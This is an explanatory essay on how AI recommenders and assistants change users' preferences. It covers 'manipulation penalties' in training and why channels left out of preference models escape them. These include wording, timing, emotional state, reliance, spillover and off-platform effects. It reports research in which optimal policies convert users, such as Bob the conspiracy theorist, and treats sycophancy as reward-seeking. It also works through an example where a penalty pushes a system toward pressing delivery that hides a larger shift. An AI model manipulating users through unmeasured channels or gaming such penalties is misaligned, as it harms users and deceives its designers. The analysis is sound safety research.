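# Influence channels left out of models of how AI interaction changes human preferences

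## How AI influence on preferences is modelled and penalised

AI systems that recommend, advise and converse can change what their users want. A video feed may turn a passing interest in cycling into a hobby, and an assistant that answers someone's political questions for a year may shift their politics. Designers who worry about such changes have proposed estimating how a system's behaviour would alter its users' preferences, then subtracting a penalty for the predicted change from the score the system is trained to increase. But these predictive models usually record only what content a person saw and what they chose, while a system can also affect people through wording, timing, mood, habit and other people.

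An assistant might send its user one news summary a day. It chooses an article, such as one about a plan to build houses on the edge of town. It also chooses the summary's wording ("120 new homes" or "another field lost"), its tone, and the time of day to send it. The user opens the summary or ignores it, and sometimes gives it a thumbs-up. The operator logs the article, whether the user opened the summary, and any thumbs-up.

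The assistant's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation, including which article to deliver, in which words and at what time. *Content* is the article and the information in it, but not how, when or in what tone the assistant delivers it. *Framing* is how the same information is worded or presented. A *channel* is any way the system's behaviour can change what the user wants.

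The user's preferences are a hidden state that can't be observed directly, so the operator has to infer from what the person opens how much they care about housing, or whether they favour the new homes. A *preference-dynamics model* predicts how that state will change after the person interacts with the system. A simple one takes today's estimated preferences and today's article and forecasts tomorrow's preferences. A designer can run it forward for a few months under two policies and compare the two forecast histories of the same user.

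To measure how much change the system caused, the designer also needs a *baseline*, a course of preferences to compare against. The simplest baseline is the user's preferences on the first day, but it is a poor one. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good. For example, a news recommender that keeps someone informed will change their beliefs. The usual alternative is the course that preferences would have taken without the system. For the news summary, that means the preferences of a user who gets no summaries but still talks to neighbours and reads the local paper. The designer can't observe that course for someone who has the assistant, so must estimate it too.

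The *manipulation penalty* is a term that the designer subtracts from the training objective in proportion to the preference change that the model predicts. For a policy π, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \text{expected reward}(\pi) - \lambda \cdot D(\text{predicted preferences under } \pi,\ \text{baseline})$$

Here D is some measure of the distance between two preference trajectories, and λ sets the penalty per unit of distance. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training for engagement or approval. As λ grows, training favours policies that keep the user's preferences close to the baseline, and if λ is large enough, the best policy may be to send nothing.

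### Why changing the user can pay

A system that collects reward over many interactions can earn high reward either by serving the preferences its user already has or by bringing about preferences that are easier to serve. If alarmed readers open more summaries than calm readers do, a policy that leaves the user more alarmed will get more openings next month, and training that rewards openings will favour that policy whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

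*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent acting step by step. A Markov decision process has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, and a single reward function that scores every step. The extended version, called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" of the person. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ describes how an action changes both the world and the person. The same action can therefore earn different scores, depending on the cognitive state from which the person judges it.

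In the paper's main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook. Bob scores exposure at −100 with his original outlook and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. The payoffs for doing nothing can be taken from a mathematically identical example in the same paper, where they are +10 from the original state and −100 from the influenced one.

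Suppose the objective adds up, over H steps, the score that Bob gives each step at the time:

$$R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_H}(a_H)$$

Here $a_k$ is the system's action at step k, and $\theta_k$ is Bob's cognitive state when the system takes it. Over H steps, exposing Bob every time earns −100 once and +100 each time after that, for a total of 100(H − 2). Leaving him alone earns 10H. Over two steps, exposure earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the system should leave him alone. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. When there are three or more steps, the optimal policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though he objected strongly at the start.

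The scores favour converting Bob because he goes on to enjoy a great many steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that using this total to justify the conversion assumes that welfare adds up over time and that scores from different selves share a common scale. Philosophers and economists contest both assumptions. Letting the original Bob strengthen his objection until it outweighs the later enjoyment doesn't help, because the later Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on doing this without end.

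Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chat assistants that learn from human ratings come closer to an objective in which the person judges the whole exchange afterwards. This second objective is worse in Bob's case, because a single step is enough for exposure to raise the reward, as Bob gives his score after exposure has changed him. Carroll and colleagues interpret sycophancy in language models this way, since flattery, an air of authority or hiding information can each win a rater's approval.

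The result does not depend on Bob's particular numbers. For settings with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them, the paper proves that if the average long-run reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change. Shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem. Some influence takes many steps and disappears when the system optimises over only a few, but clickbait brings reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a short horizon leaves out that loss.

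Judging every step by Bob's first-day preferences would protect the original Bob, but it would also lock in whatever state a person started from. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy would be to keep him one, and to steer him back if his views began to change. This is one reason to measure against a moving baseline.

A penalty can remove the incentive in this example. Suppose the designer subtracts 90 from the system's reward for each step at which the model forecasts Bob in the influenced state. Each of those steps then yields 10, the same as doing nothing with the original Bob, so the system never recovers the initial −100 and does best to leave him alone at any horizon. The penalty depends entirely on the forecast, so if the system changed Bob through a channel for which the model has no variable, the forecast would show the original Bob throughout and the penalty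 would be zero.

### Influence, preference change and manipulation

*Influence* is the broadest of the three terms. In the dynamic-reward formalism, a policy influences a person if the probabilities of the person's possible sequences of cognitive states differ from what they would be under inaction. This definition requires deciding what counts as inaction. For a feed that can show either clickbait or ordinary news, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Preference change* means that a person comes to want something different, whether or not the system caused it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that some preference change is permissible and some is manipulation, and that people have preferences about how their preferences form. For example, the reader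 of the news summary might be glad to have come to care about housing by reading about it, but resent the same change if it came from a month of frightening messages at bedtime.

There is no agreed definition of *manipulation*. Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort the existing proposals along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each axis has problems. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it. Intent is hard to establish without access to the system's internal model of the world. Asking people whether a system influenced them covertly is unreliable, because they may not know and because the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Influence can also exploit people's inertia without clearly harming them. For example, making organ donation the default raises registrations in this way, and many people consider that a benefit.

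Recent papers disagree on what counts as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as the harmful part of persuasion, the part that subverts a person's reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises the exploitation of vulnerabilities, often covertly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises an undisclosed objective and treats whether the influence benefits the user as a separate question. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". An honest summary that changed the user's mind about the new homes would meet that last definition but not the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious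 among researchers.

The mathematics cannot settle the matter either. The Bob example, which supplied the do-nothing payoffs, has a counterpart with exactly the same actions, transitions and scores, but about an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired, scrolling on the couch, and does not want a nudge to exercise. Once energised, she is glad of the nudge and would want it even on days when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would have the trainer nudge Diana. "Manipulation penalty" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the penalty applies to predicted preference change, and deciding whether that change was manipulation takes a further judgement.

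### Channels that a fitted model may lack

In principle, the dynamic-reward formalism can represent nearly everything that an assistant can do to a person. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, and Carroll and colleagues list beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. An action can be a whole message, including its wording and the time it is sent. But someone who fits such a model to data has to choose which variables to include, and usually chooses those that the operator already logs. For instance, the recommender method that Carroll and other colleagues published in 2022 infers preferences from a user's history.

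An *omitted channel* is an influence channel that exists in the world but has no variable in the preference-dynamics model. Six matter here, and they differ in what the model would need to represent them.

| What the model lacks | Omitted channel | In the news-summary case |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the action | Framing | The same facts under "another field lost" instead of "120 new homes" |
| A feature of the action | Timing | Eleven at night instead of half past seven in the morning |
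| A part of the user's state | Emotional state | A user who is anxious after a bad week, and whom the tone makes more so |
| A part of the user's state | Reliance | A user who drops the local paper and asks the assistant what to think |
| A person or setting | Spillover | A sister who never used the assistant but hears its version at dinner |
| A person or setting | Off-platform effect | A petition signed at the library, of which the operator has no record |

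Framing and timing are the easiest omissions to fix in principle. The operator's servers already store each message's text and the time it was sent, so a designer could add both as inputs. Until then, the model makes the same forecast for every message about a given article, regardless of wording or timing.

Emotional state and *reliance* are harder to model because, like preferences, they are hidden. Reliance is the user's habit of depending on the assistant for judgements, decisions or support. Clicks may partly reflect either one, but if a user clicks on more crime stories during an anxious week, a model whose only hidden variable is topic preference will register a growing interest in crime stories. Reliance also builds slowly and changes how much every later message can influence the user.

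Modelling *spillover*, an effect of one person's interaction on people who took no part in it, requires adding other people to the model, not just another variable for the user. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their formalism could extend to the changing preferences of a whole group, but their worked example includes only Bob. An *off-platform effect* arises or appears outside the data that the operator records. The user's own preferences may have changed, but the only sign may be a vote or a conversation that the operator did not record.

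The groups overlap in practice. For example, a worried tone is a feature of the message, the worry it causes is part of the user's state, and the user may pass that worry on to a spouse.

In the framework of Franklin and colleagues, preferences depend on a person's behaviour, what they are able to do, and their physical and social environment, which includes time, location, language and the conduct of other people. A model built from articles and clicks covers only a small part of these influences.

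The problem here is a missing variable, which is different from a variable that is included but badly estimated. Suppose the model has an input for the hour a message is sent, but the assistant has hardly ever sent one at night. The forecast for 11 p.m. will be poor, but a few thousand late messages would improve it, and the designer could widen the error bars in the meantime. If the model has no input for the hour, more data of the same kind won't help. The model will still give the same forecast for night and morning, with no indication that the two differ.

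Designers sometimes leave an influence path out of a model on purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe proposals to optimise a system using a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs have no effect on certain parts of the user's state, so that the system has no incentive to change them. This works only if the system learns from the inaccurate model alone. A system that learns from real people's clicks and ratings can learn by accident to use a path that the designer left out.

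Assistants of late 2026 can use most of these channels. The closest feature to the news summary is ChatGPT Pulse, which draws on conversations, memory and connected apps to suggest things the user has not asked for (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*). OpenAI also sells agents called dots. *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and keeps working between conversations. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that Plus subscribers worldwide could have one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that ChatGPT became better at recognising the user's local time in August and that dots began texting some American users unprompted in October. The notes also cover a choice of voices, work on websites where the user has signed in, and a plugin that reads the user's messages and sends new ones to other people.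 By default, the user must approve the text and recipients before the plugin sends a message.

Anthropic's assistant Claude has similar reach. The company's *What's new in Claude* lists memory across conversations, a voice mode, and help with drafting messages and creating calendar invitations. Its *Release notes* (2026) add scheduled tasks, and optional break reminders and quiet hours that give the user some control over timing.

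## What published models of preference change record

Listing a published model's inputs shows which channels it omits. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) turned the manipulation penalty into a working procedure in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They designed it for feeds of ready-made items, some months before the public release of ChatGPT. Later models take in much more text but still omit most of the six channels.

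### The 2022 recommender model

At each step the recommender shows the user a *slate*, meaning a list of items, and the user picks one. The method uses no other data. It describes each item by a vector of features $x$ and the user's preferences at step $t$ by a vector $u_t$. The inner product $u_t^\top x$ gives the item's value to the user, so an item is worth most when the two vectors point the same way. Preferences belong to a larger internal state $z_t$, which can also contain beliefs or moods. That state changes according to a probability rule

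$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the slate. The slate is therefore the only thing through which the system can affect the user. Both wordings of the housing summary would be the same slate, as long as the features describe the article and not its summary.

Because $u_t$ is hidden, the method needs a rule that connects preferences to picks. Carroll and colleagues assume one, a standard formula from economics called the conditional logit:

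$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate made up of items of type $x$, and β sets how reliably the user picks what they like. At β = 0 the user's picks follow the make-up of the slate, while at a high β they pick their favourite nearly every time. The paper defends the assumption as almost necessary because, without it, a designer would have to infer from the same picks both what people want and how those wants determine their picks.

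The forecasts come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with only two layers. It uses a user's past slates and picks to predict a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts that distribution into a forecast of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until its forecasts match the recorded picks. To preview a new policy before any real user has been exposed to it, the designer lets the policy propose a slate, draws a pick from the forecast, adds both to the history and repeats. The average of many such runs is the expected course of preferences under that policy.

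The penalty compares this course with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the course that preferences would have taken under a recommender that shows items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. For either baseline, the distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $u_t^{\pi}$ are the preferences under the policy and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ those of the baseline. It measures how much more the user values the items they picked than they would have valued them with the baseline preferences. If a feed has turned someone towards crime stories, they value those stories highly now and would have valued them little before, so D is large. Subtracting the two distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, leaves

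$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\, r(\text{current}) + \nu_1\, r(\text{initial}) + \nu_2\, r(\text{random})$$

where each $r$ is the value of the same picks under a different set of preferences. The experiments gave the three terms equal weight.

Users in the baseline still use the app, only with a random recommender, so the effects of anything the app does to everyone alike, such as sending alerts at bedtime, cancel out of the comparison.

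### What the test found, and what it could not have found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare its estimates with the true preferences only in simulation. They represented preferences as angles on a circle, with users starting near 130°. Users' choices were most predictable when their preferences were near 80° or, especially, 270°, so the recommender could gain more from users with those preferences. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the coming feed to satisfy. The data were 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used for training, and the recommender could choose among six slate distributions. Users shown random slates drifted towards 80°, while reinforcement learning without a penalty drove users to 270°.

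| Reinforcement learning | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised system predictably leads on the sum, because it was trained on it. The middle columns are more informative. By the standards users held at the start, the items that the unpenalised system led them to pick had slightly negative value. The penalised system avoided this but had about 30% less engagement, which the paper describes as slightly lower.

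Those figures come from training and scoring with full access to how the simulated users worked. A real designer would have only the learned model, but the penalty still helped under that restriction. A penalised policy trained entirely inside the learned model reached a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. However, the learned model underestimated the shift in preferences. For the unpenalised policy in the table, the true distance from the random-recommender baseline was 8.58 (7.49 plus 1.09), and the learned model estimated it at 3.53. It missed more than half of the shift even though the shift came entirely through slates, which it had as input. It still ranked the policies correctly.

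This experiment could not have exposed an omitted channel. The simulated users did not react to wording or time of day, and no friends or experiences outside the feed influenced them. The recommender could not have exploited such reactions anyway, since it could only choose among six mixtures of content. The result is therefore evidence that the penalty can work when the model contains every route of influence, but it does not show what happens when one is missing.

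Carroll and colleagues tested the method with a choice rule that had the wrong values of β across the range of preferences. The method's predictions stayed close to those of an ideal estimator that had the users' true dynamics, though larger errors in the rule made them worse. Forecasts of held-out picks also got worse as the rule got more wrong, so a designer with real data could use them to improve the rule. But the faulty rule still had the right inputs. A designer could detect a missing input from held-out picks only if that input varied in the records and altered what people picked.

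The paper acknowledges other limits. It says that real preferences probably change through beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about what the feed will show next, and that capturing this might take far more data, and more varied data. The experiments use a setting chosen so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, which won't happen in every real setting. The paper treats preferences as whatever explains a momentary choice, which is a poor guide to what someone wants over years. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, although the paper notes that adding a "none of these" option would fix that.

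### Rules of change written by hand

Other work from 2022 wrote down the rule of preference change directly instead of learning it. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. With preferences $p_t$ and a recommended item $q_t$, both vectors of length one, the update is

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\, q_t$$

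where η sets the size of the step and the result is rescaled to length one. If the recommender repeats a single item, the user ends up fully devoted to it or fully opposed, depending only on which side of indifference they started. With η = 0.1, a user whose affinity for an item starts at 0.1 on a scale that ends at 1 reaches about 0.74 after 25 showings and above 0.99 after 50. Maximising ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model, since any item the user mildly likes will do.

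Dean and Morgenstern address the harder problem of serving people well without changing their preferences. They construct a way of mixing items that leaves preferences approximately where they began, provided the catalogue is varied enough. This guarantee is attractive to anyone worried about manipulation, but it doesn't cover how items are presented, because the model updates preferences using only the item and the current preference. For example, it would not cover the effect of an assistant writing every summary in an alarmed voice, even if the assistant followed the prescribed mixture of articles exactly.

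Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, took their rules from experimental psychology. *Mere exposure* is the tendency to like what is familiar. Their rule for it moves the preference vector π a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever item $v$ the user sees:

$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

*Operant conditioning* is learning from reward. Its rule compares the user's rating of an item with a running average of past ratings, then moves preferences towards items that were better than expected and away from those that were worse. *Hedonic adaptation* is the fading of any change in happiness. Its rule pulls preferences back to a fixed baseline $\bar\pi$ by $\gamma(\bar\pi - \pi_t)$, whatever the recommender shows.

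The first rule leaves out an effect of presentation found in the psychology research behind it. In an experiment with pictures of invented products, each extra showing raised people's ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. Curmei and colleagues report both numbers and note that the strength of the effect might depend on how conspicuous the exposure is, but their model uses a single γ for all exposures. They suggest elsewhere that a music service could let γ vary with context, such as background listening. This would change the equation only slightly, but someone would have to measure γ in each context.

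A model that covers only content can still reveal manipulation that ordinary measures miss. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows only items lying in the direction in which the user's preferences have just moved. Under the mere-exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and variety by pushing simulated users in circles through the space of tastes. Curmei and colleagues did not fit any of their rules for preference change to data, and their operant conditioning rule produced swings between enthusiasm and boredom for which they knew of no psychological evidence. They criticize Carroll and colleagues for basing the simulated users in their 2022 method on an economic theory of chosen preferences without asking whether the theory describes people who use recommenders.

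Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, found much the same structure across the field. In the models of viewers they survey, the hidden state is a preference or opinion, the recommended content changes it, and the observed data are ratings or clicks. Some models add boredom, loyalty or seasonal tastes. Research on viewers and research on content creators had developed largely separately.

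### Models of 2025 and 2026

Since then, the theory has broadened, notably in the dynamic-reward formalism of 2024, and researchers have had large sets of real records to fit models to. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates a choice model on Netflix data. It condenses the sequence of titles a person has watched into a current preference state and separately estimates how much a recommendation sways the next choice. In this model, a recommendation the viewer ignores leaves the preference state unchanged.

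Models trained on chatbot data can respond to wording, because their input is now the conversation itself. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a language model to play the user, on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. The model writes the user's next message from the conversation so far and a short statement of what the user is after, so it can respond differently to a worried reply from the assistant than to a neutral one. But GPT-4o wrote that statement after reading the complete conversation, and the user's aim then stays fixed. In one of the quality tests, the assistant suggests a change of subject, and the simulator scores well if it refuses. This suits measuring how well an assistant helps with coding, where a distractible user would spoil the test, but it is wrong for studying influence because it favours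 simulated users whom the assistant cannot divert.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) adds a hidden state to this kind of simulator. From the second user message on, the model writes a "latent evaluation state" before each message. This state can represent some of what a person feels about a reply. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the states used for training, so they record that model's interpretation of the user rather than anything the user reported.

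In other recent models, preferences change for reasons other than the assistant. *HyperTrace* (2026), a method for personalising chatbots, assumes that each session begins with a need drawn from the user's wider interests, and that this need determines which of several candidate replies the user will choose. Someone who prefers direct answers when asking about code, for example, may want chattier ones in the evening. The model includes users' tastes in wording, but its equations don't let wording change those tastes. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates simulated users whose preferences change after life events such as a new career. Each change affects two to five related preferences together. In the generator, 15% of events change preferences, close to the 17.5% measured in people. *HorizonBench* therefore includes the effects of life off the platform on preferences, but omits the assistant's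 effects on that life.

The model that treats framing most fully is a model of beliefs. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a proposition with GPT-5 and asked them after each of its messages how far they agreed. About half barely changed their answers. The rest changed them a lot early on, then partly changed them back. The model represents a person as a small network in which the proposition is linked to supporting beliefs, on average between three and four of them. A language model splits each message into claims and scores every claim for logic, emotional appeal and appeal to authority. Those scores affect how much the claim changes the beliefs, so the same claim can have different effects when it is worded differently.

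A language-model judge rated this simulation about as human-like as the real transcripts, 81 versus 80 out of 100. The evidence about which wording persuades people is weaker. Appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts, both in a group of 32 people and in 750 earlier debates, while appeals to logic and emotion had no clear overall effect. Each simulated person also always responds to the same one of these three styles, so the simulation cannot show someone becoming easier to frighten during an anxious week.

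| Model | What goes in | What can change the simulated user | Which of the six channels it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2022 | Slates and picks | The slate | None |
| Dean and Morgenstern, 2022 | Item and current preferences | The item | None |
| Curmei and colleagues, 2022 | Item, preferences and past ratings | The item, or a return to baseline | None |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, 2025 | Viewing history and recommendations | Titles watched | None |
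| Naous and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed aim and conversation text | The conversation, but not the aim | Framing |
| *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, 2026 | Conversation text and inferred evaluation | Each reply | Framing, and emotional state in part |
| *HyperTrace*, 2026 | Queries, candidate replies and selections | A new need each session | Framing, as a taste only |
| *HorizonBench*, 2026 | Life events and current preferences | Life events | None, though outside events appear as causes |
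| Moore and colleagues, 2026 | Claims and their rhetorical scores | Each claim, weighted by its rhetoric | Framing |

No model in the table has a variable for the time of day a message arrives, for reliance, or for anyone other than the user. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a separate variable for presentation, but its model is a theoretical sketch that has not been fitted to data.

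### A system that counts its own prompts

A counterexample from mobile health is HeartSteps, a phone application that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, at times the user has chosen, its learning algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion suited to conditions such as the weather and the user's location. Its reward depends on the number of steps the user takes in the next half hour. An algorithm that optimized only for that half hour would send too many suggestions, because a prompt tends to help now but make later prompts less welcome.

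Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, therefore gave the algorithm a "dosage" variable, a fading count of recent prompts:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the user received a suggestion since the last decision}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each prompt adds 1 to the dosage. A day later, after five more decisions, 0.77 of that remains, and after a week 0.17 remains. If someone received a suggestion at every opportunity, their dosage would approach 20. Each night, the algorithm estimates how much one more prompt would reduce future steps at each dosage. During the day, it sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that the immediate benefit exceeds that reduction, kept between 10% and 80% so that the algorithm continues to learn.

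The dosage variable stands in for burden and habituation, which a wristband cannot measure. Liao and colleagues added it because of what they had seen in an earlier trial, in which 37 adults had a 30% chance of receiving a suggestion at each decision point for 42 days. When people had recently received many suggestions, a new one had less effect and their later activity was lower. The researchers could detect this only because random assignment produced periods with many suggestions and periods with few.

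*Did we personalize?* (2023) re-examined a trial with 91 users in which the deployed algorithm kept the variable. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reviews four deployments and still lists burden, habituation and disengagement among the reasons not to prompt too often.

Dosage records how densely messages arrive, which is one part of the timing channel. It doesn't record their wording, and the algorithm uses it to protect future step counts, not preferences. But the algorithm computes dosage entirely from its record of the messages it sent, so it needs no new information about the user.

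### Why content dominates

This is partly because the early models described feeds. A newspaper had already written the headline when a recommender chose the article, so the wording came with the item. An assistant writes its own sentences and can word them differently for each person, so framing can vary separately from content. The models of 2022 had little reason to represent this.

What a model can record also depends on what operators log. Dean and colleagues treat measurability as a basic choice in designing a model, since watch time and clicks are easy to observe while a person's psychological state may be impossible to observe. Chat logs are richer than click logs but have similar gaps. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that WildChat contains full transcripts along with rough location, request headers and scrambled network addresses. A researcher can recover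 wording and some timing from these, but not whether the user was anxious or whom they talked to afterwards.

A model can also learn the effect of something only if it varies in the data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that the widely used million-conversation version of WildChat covers only two assistants, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers trained a second simulator on a later collection, with different assistants, to check whether their results carried over. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both waited for the user to write first, so that version of WildChat contains no unprompted messages from which a model could learn what an assistant's timing does. Content, however, varies constantly on any platform, and Carroll and colleagues added more variety by generating half of their histories with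 randomly chosen slates.

Finally, content takes little compute to simulate. One step of Dean and Morgenstern's model takes a multiplication and an addition of vectors, and Carroll and colleagues trained each of their policies in under half an hour on a laptop. Simulating spillover, by contrast, would need some account of what people pass on to each other.

Anyone can prompt a language model to play a user, and it will react to any wording, but its reactions may not resemble a person's. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) showed 391 people three messages from peers on subjects such as universal basic income, then repeated the exercise with language models given each participant's background and starting opinion. The models reproduced the people's changes of mind poorly. In the comparison by Moore and colleagues, an ordinary prompted model scored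 65 for human-likeness, while real people scored 80. It also shifted towards a deliberately naive persuader that failed to persuade the belief network. A preference-dynamics model trained on such simulated users would have wording among its inputs but could still be wrong about how wording affects people.

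## Why a penalty charges nothing for an omitted channel

Even if a model perfectly forecasts the effects of content, a system penalised using that model can still influence people by other means without penalty. This follows from a few lines of algebra and holds however large the penalty is.

Split each of the assistant's actions into content x and delivery c. For the news summary, x is the article, and c covers the wording, the tone and the hour. Let R(x, c) be the reward that the system really earns by sending that article in that way. Let P(x) be the preference change that the model predicts, which depends on x alone because the model has no input for delivery. Training searches for the action that maximises

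$$R(x,c) - \lambda P(x)$$

Now hold the article fixed and compare two deliveries, c and c′. The penalty is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$[R(x,c) - \lambda P(x)] - [R(x,c') - \lambda P(x)] = R(x,c) - R(x,c')$$

Because the penalty $P(x)$ depends only on the article $x$, the system delivers each article in whichever way earns the most reward, as it would with no penalty. If $R^*(x)$ is the reward from article $x$ with that delivery, the system chooses the $x$ that maximises $R^*(x) - \lambda P(x)$. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ can change which article it sends, but not how it sends a given article.

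The algebra also guarantees that the forecasts will look good. Suppose article x is best at one value of λ and article x′ is best at a higher value λ′. Adding the two inequalities that express this gives

$$(\lambda' - \lambda)\,[P(x) - P(x')] \ge 0$$

so the predicted change can only fall or stay the same as the penalty grows. A designer who turns up λ will see the forecast shift shrink, whatever is happening to the users.

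### An example with four options

Suppose the assistant has two articles about the new homes, one balanced and one that gives only the objections. The assistant can send either as a neutral summary at breakfast or late at night as an urgent summary warning that time is running out. The numbers below are invented.

| Article and delivery | Reward | True shift | Predicted shift | Reward minus predicted shift | Reward minus true shift |
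|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, neutral | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced, pressing | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| One-sided, neutral | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One-sided, pressing | 7.5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The predictions are exactly right for neutral delivery, as they would be if the operator had sent only neutral summaries while collecting its data.

Without a penalty, the system sends the one-sided article neutrally, which earns a reward of 8 and causes a true shift of 4. With λ = 1, it sends the balanced article pressingly. The predicted shift falls from 4 to 0, but the true shift rises from 4 to 6. The system switches once λ exceeds 1/4, and raising λ further changes nothing because the model predicts no shift from the balanced article.

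The penalty has reduced reward and increased influence. If the designer could penalise the true shift, the system would never choose a pressing summary of the balanced article, because a neutral summary of the one-sided article earns more reward and shifts the user less. With λ = 1 on the true shift, or any λ above 3/4, the system would send the balanced article with a neutral summary.

A penalty that depends only on content cannot make the neutral version of the balanced article the best choice, however well the designer estimates the penalty. The pressing version has the same content, so it receives the same penalty, and it scores 2 higher before the penalty is applied.

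The increase in true shift depends on how content and delivery combine. Pressing delivery adds 2 to the reward from the balanced article but takes 0.5 from the one-sided article, perhaps because readers find pressure on top of alarm too much. The penalty increases the true shift when it moves the system from an article that earns more with gentle delivery to one that earns more with pressing delivery. If pressing delivery instead added the same reward to both articles, and its effect on preferences simply added to the article's own, the system would press with or without a penalty. Raising λ could then only lower the true shift or leave it unchanged, though the influence from delivery would remain.

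### What has to hold before a system uses the channel

Training pushes delivery towards pressure only if the reward responds to delivery and the penalty does not. This happens when the reward comes from real users, or from a reward model that reads whole messages, while the penalty comes from a content-only model. If both come from the same content-only simulator, every delivery of an article scores the same, so training doesn't favour any of them. This was the case for Carroll and colleagues' 2022 policies that trained entirely inside the learned model. Delivery in such a system can still be harmful, since it may keep whatever habits it started with. The incentive towards pressure appears once engineers continue the training on real users' article openings or ratings.

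The system also needs some control over delivery, and a recommender choosing among ready-made items has very little. The delivery must also change what people want. A brighter icon that gets people to open more summaries without changing what they want doesn't cause the kind of harm the penalty is meant to prevent.

Finally, training has to be thorough enough to find the delivery that earns more reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how exploiting a flawed reward depends on an agent's abilities. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game, then scored them on the reward the designer wanted. One type of flaw, which they call "scope", is measuring the right thing over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways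 may push congestion onto local streets. A content-only penalty has this flaw because it measures only the preference change that comes through content.

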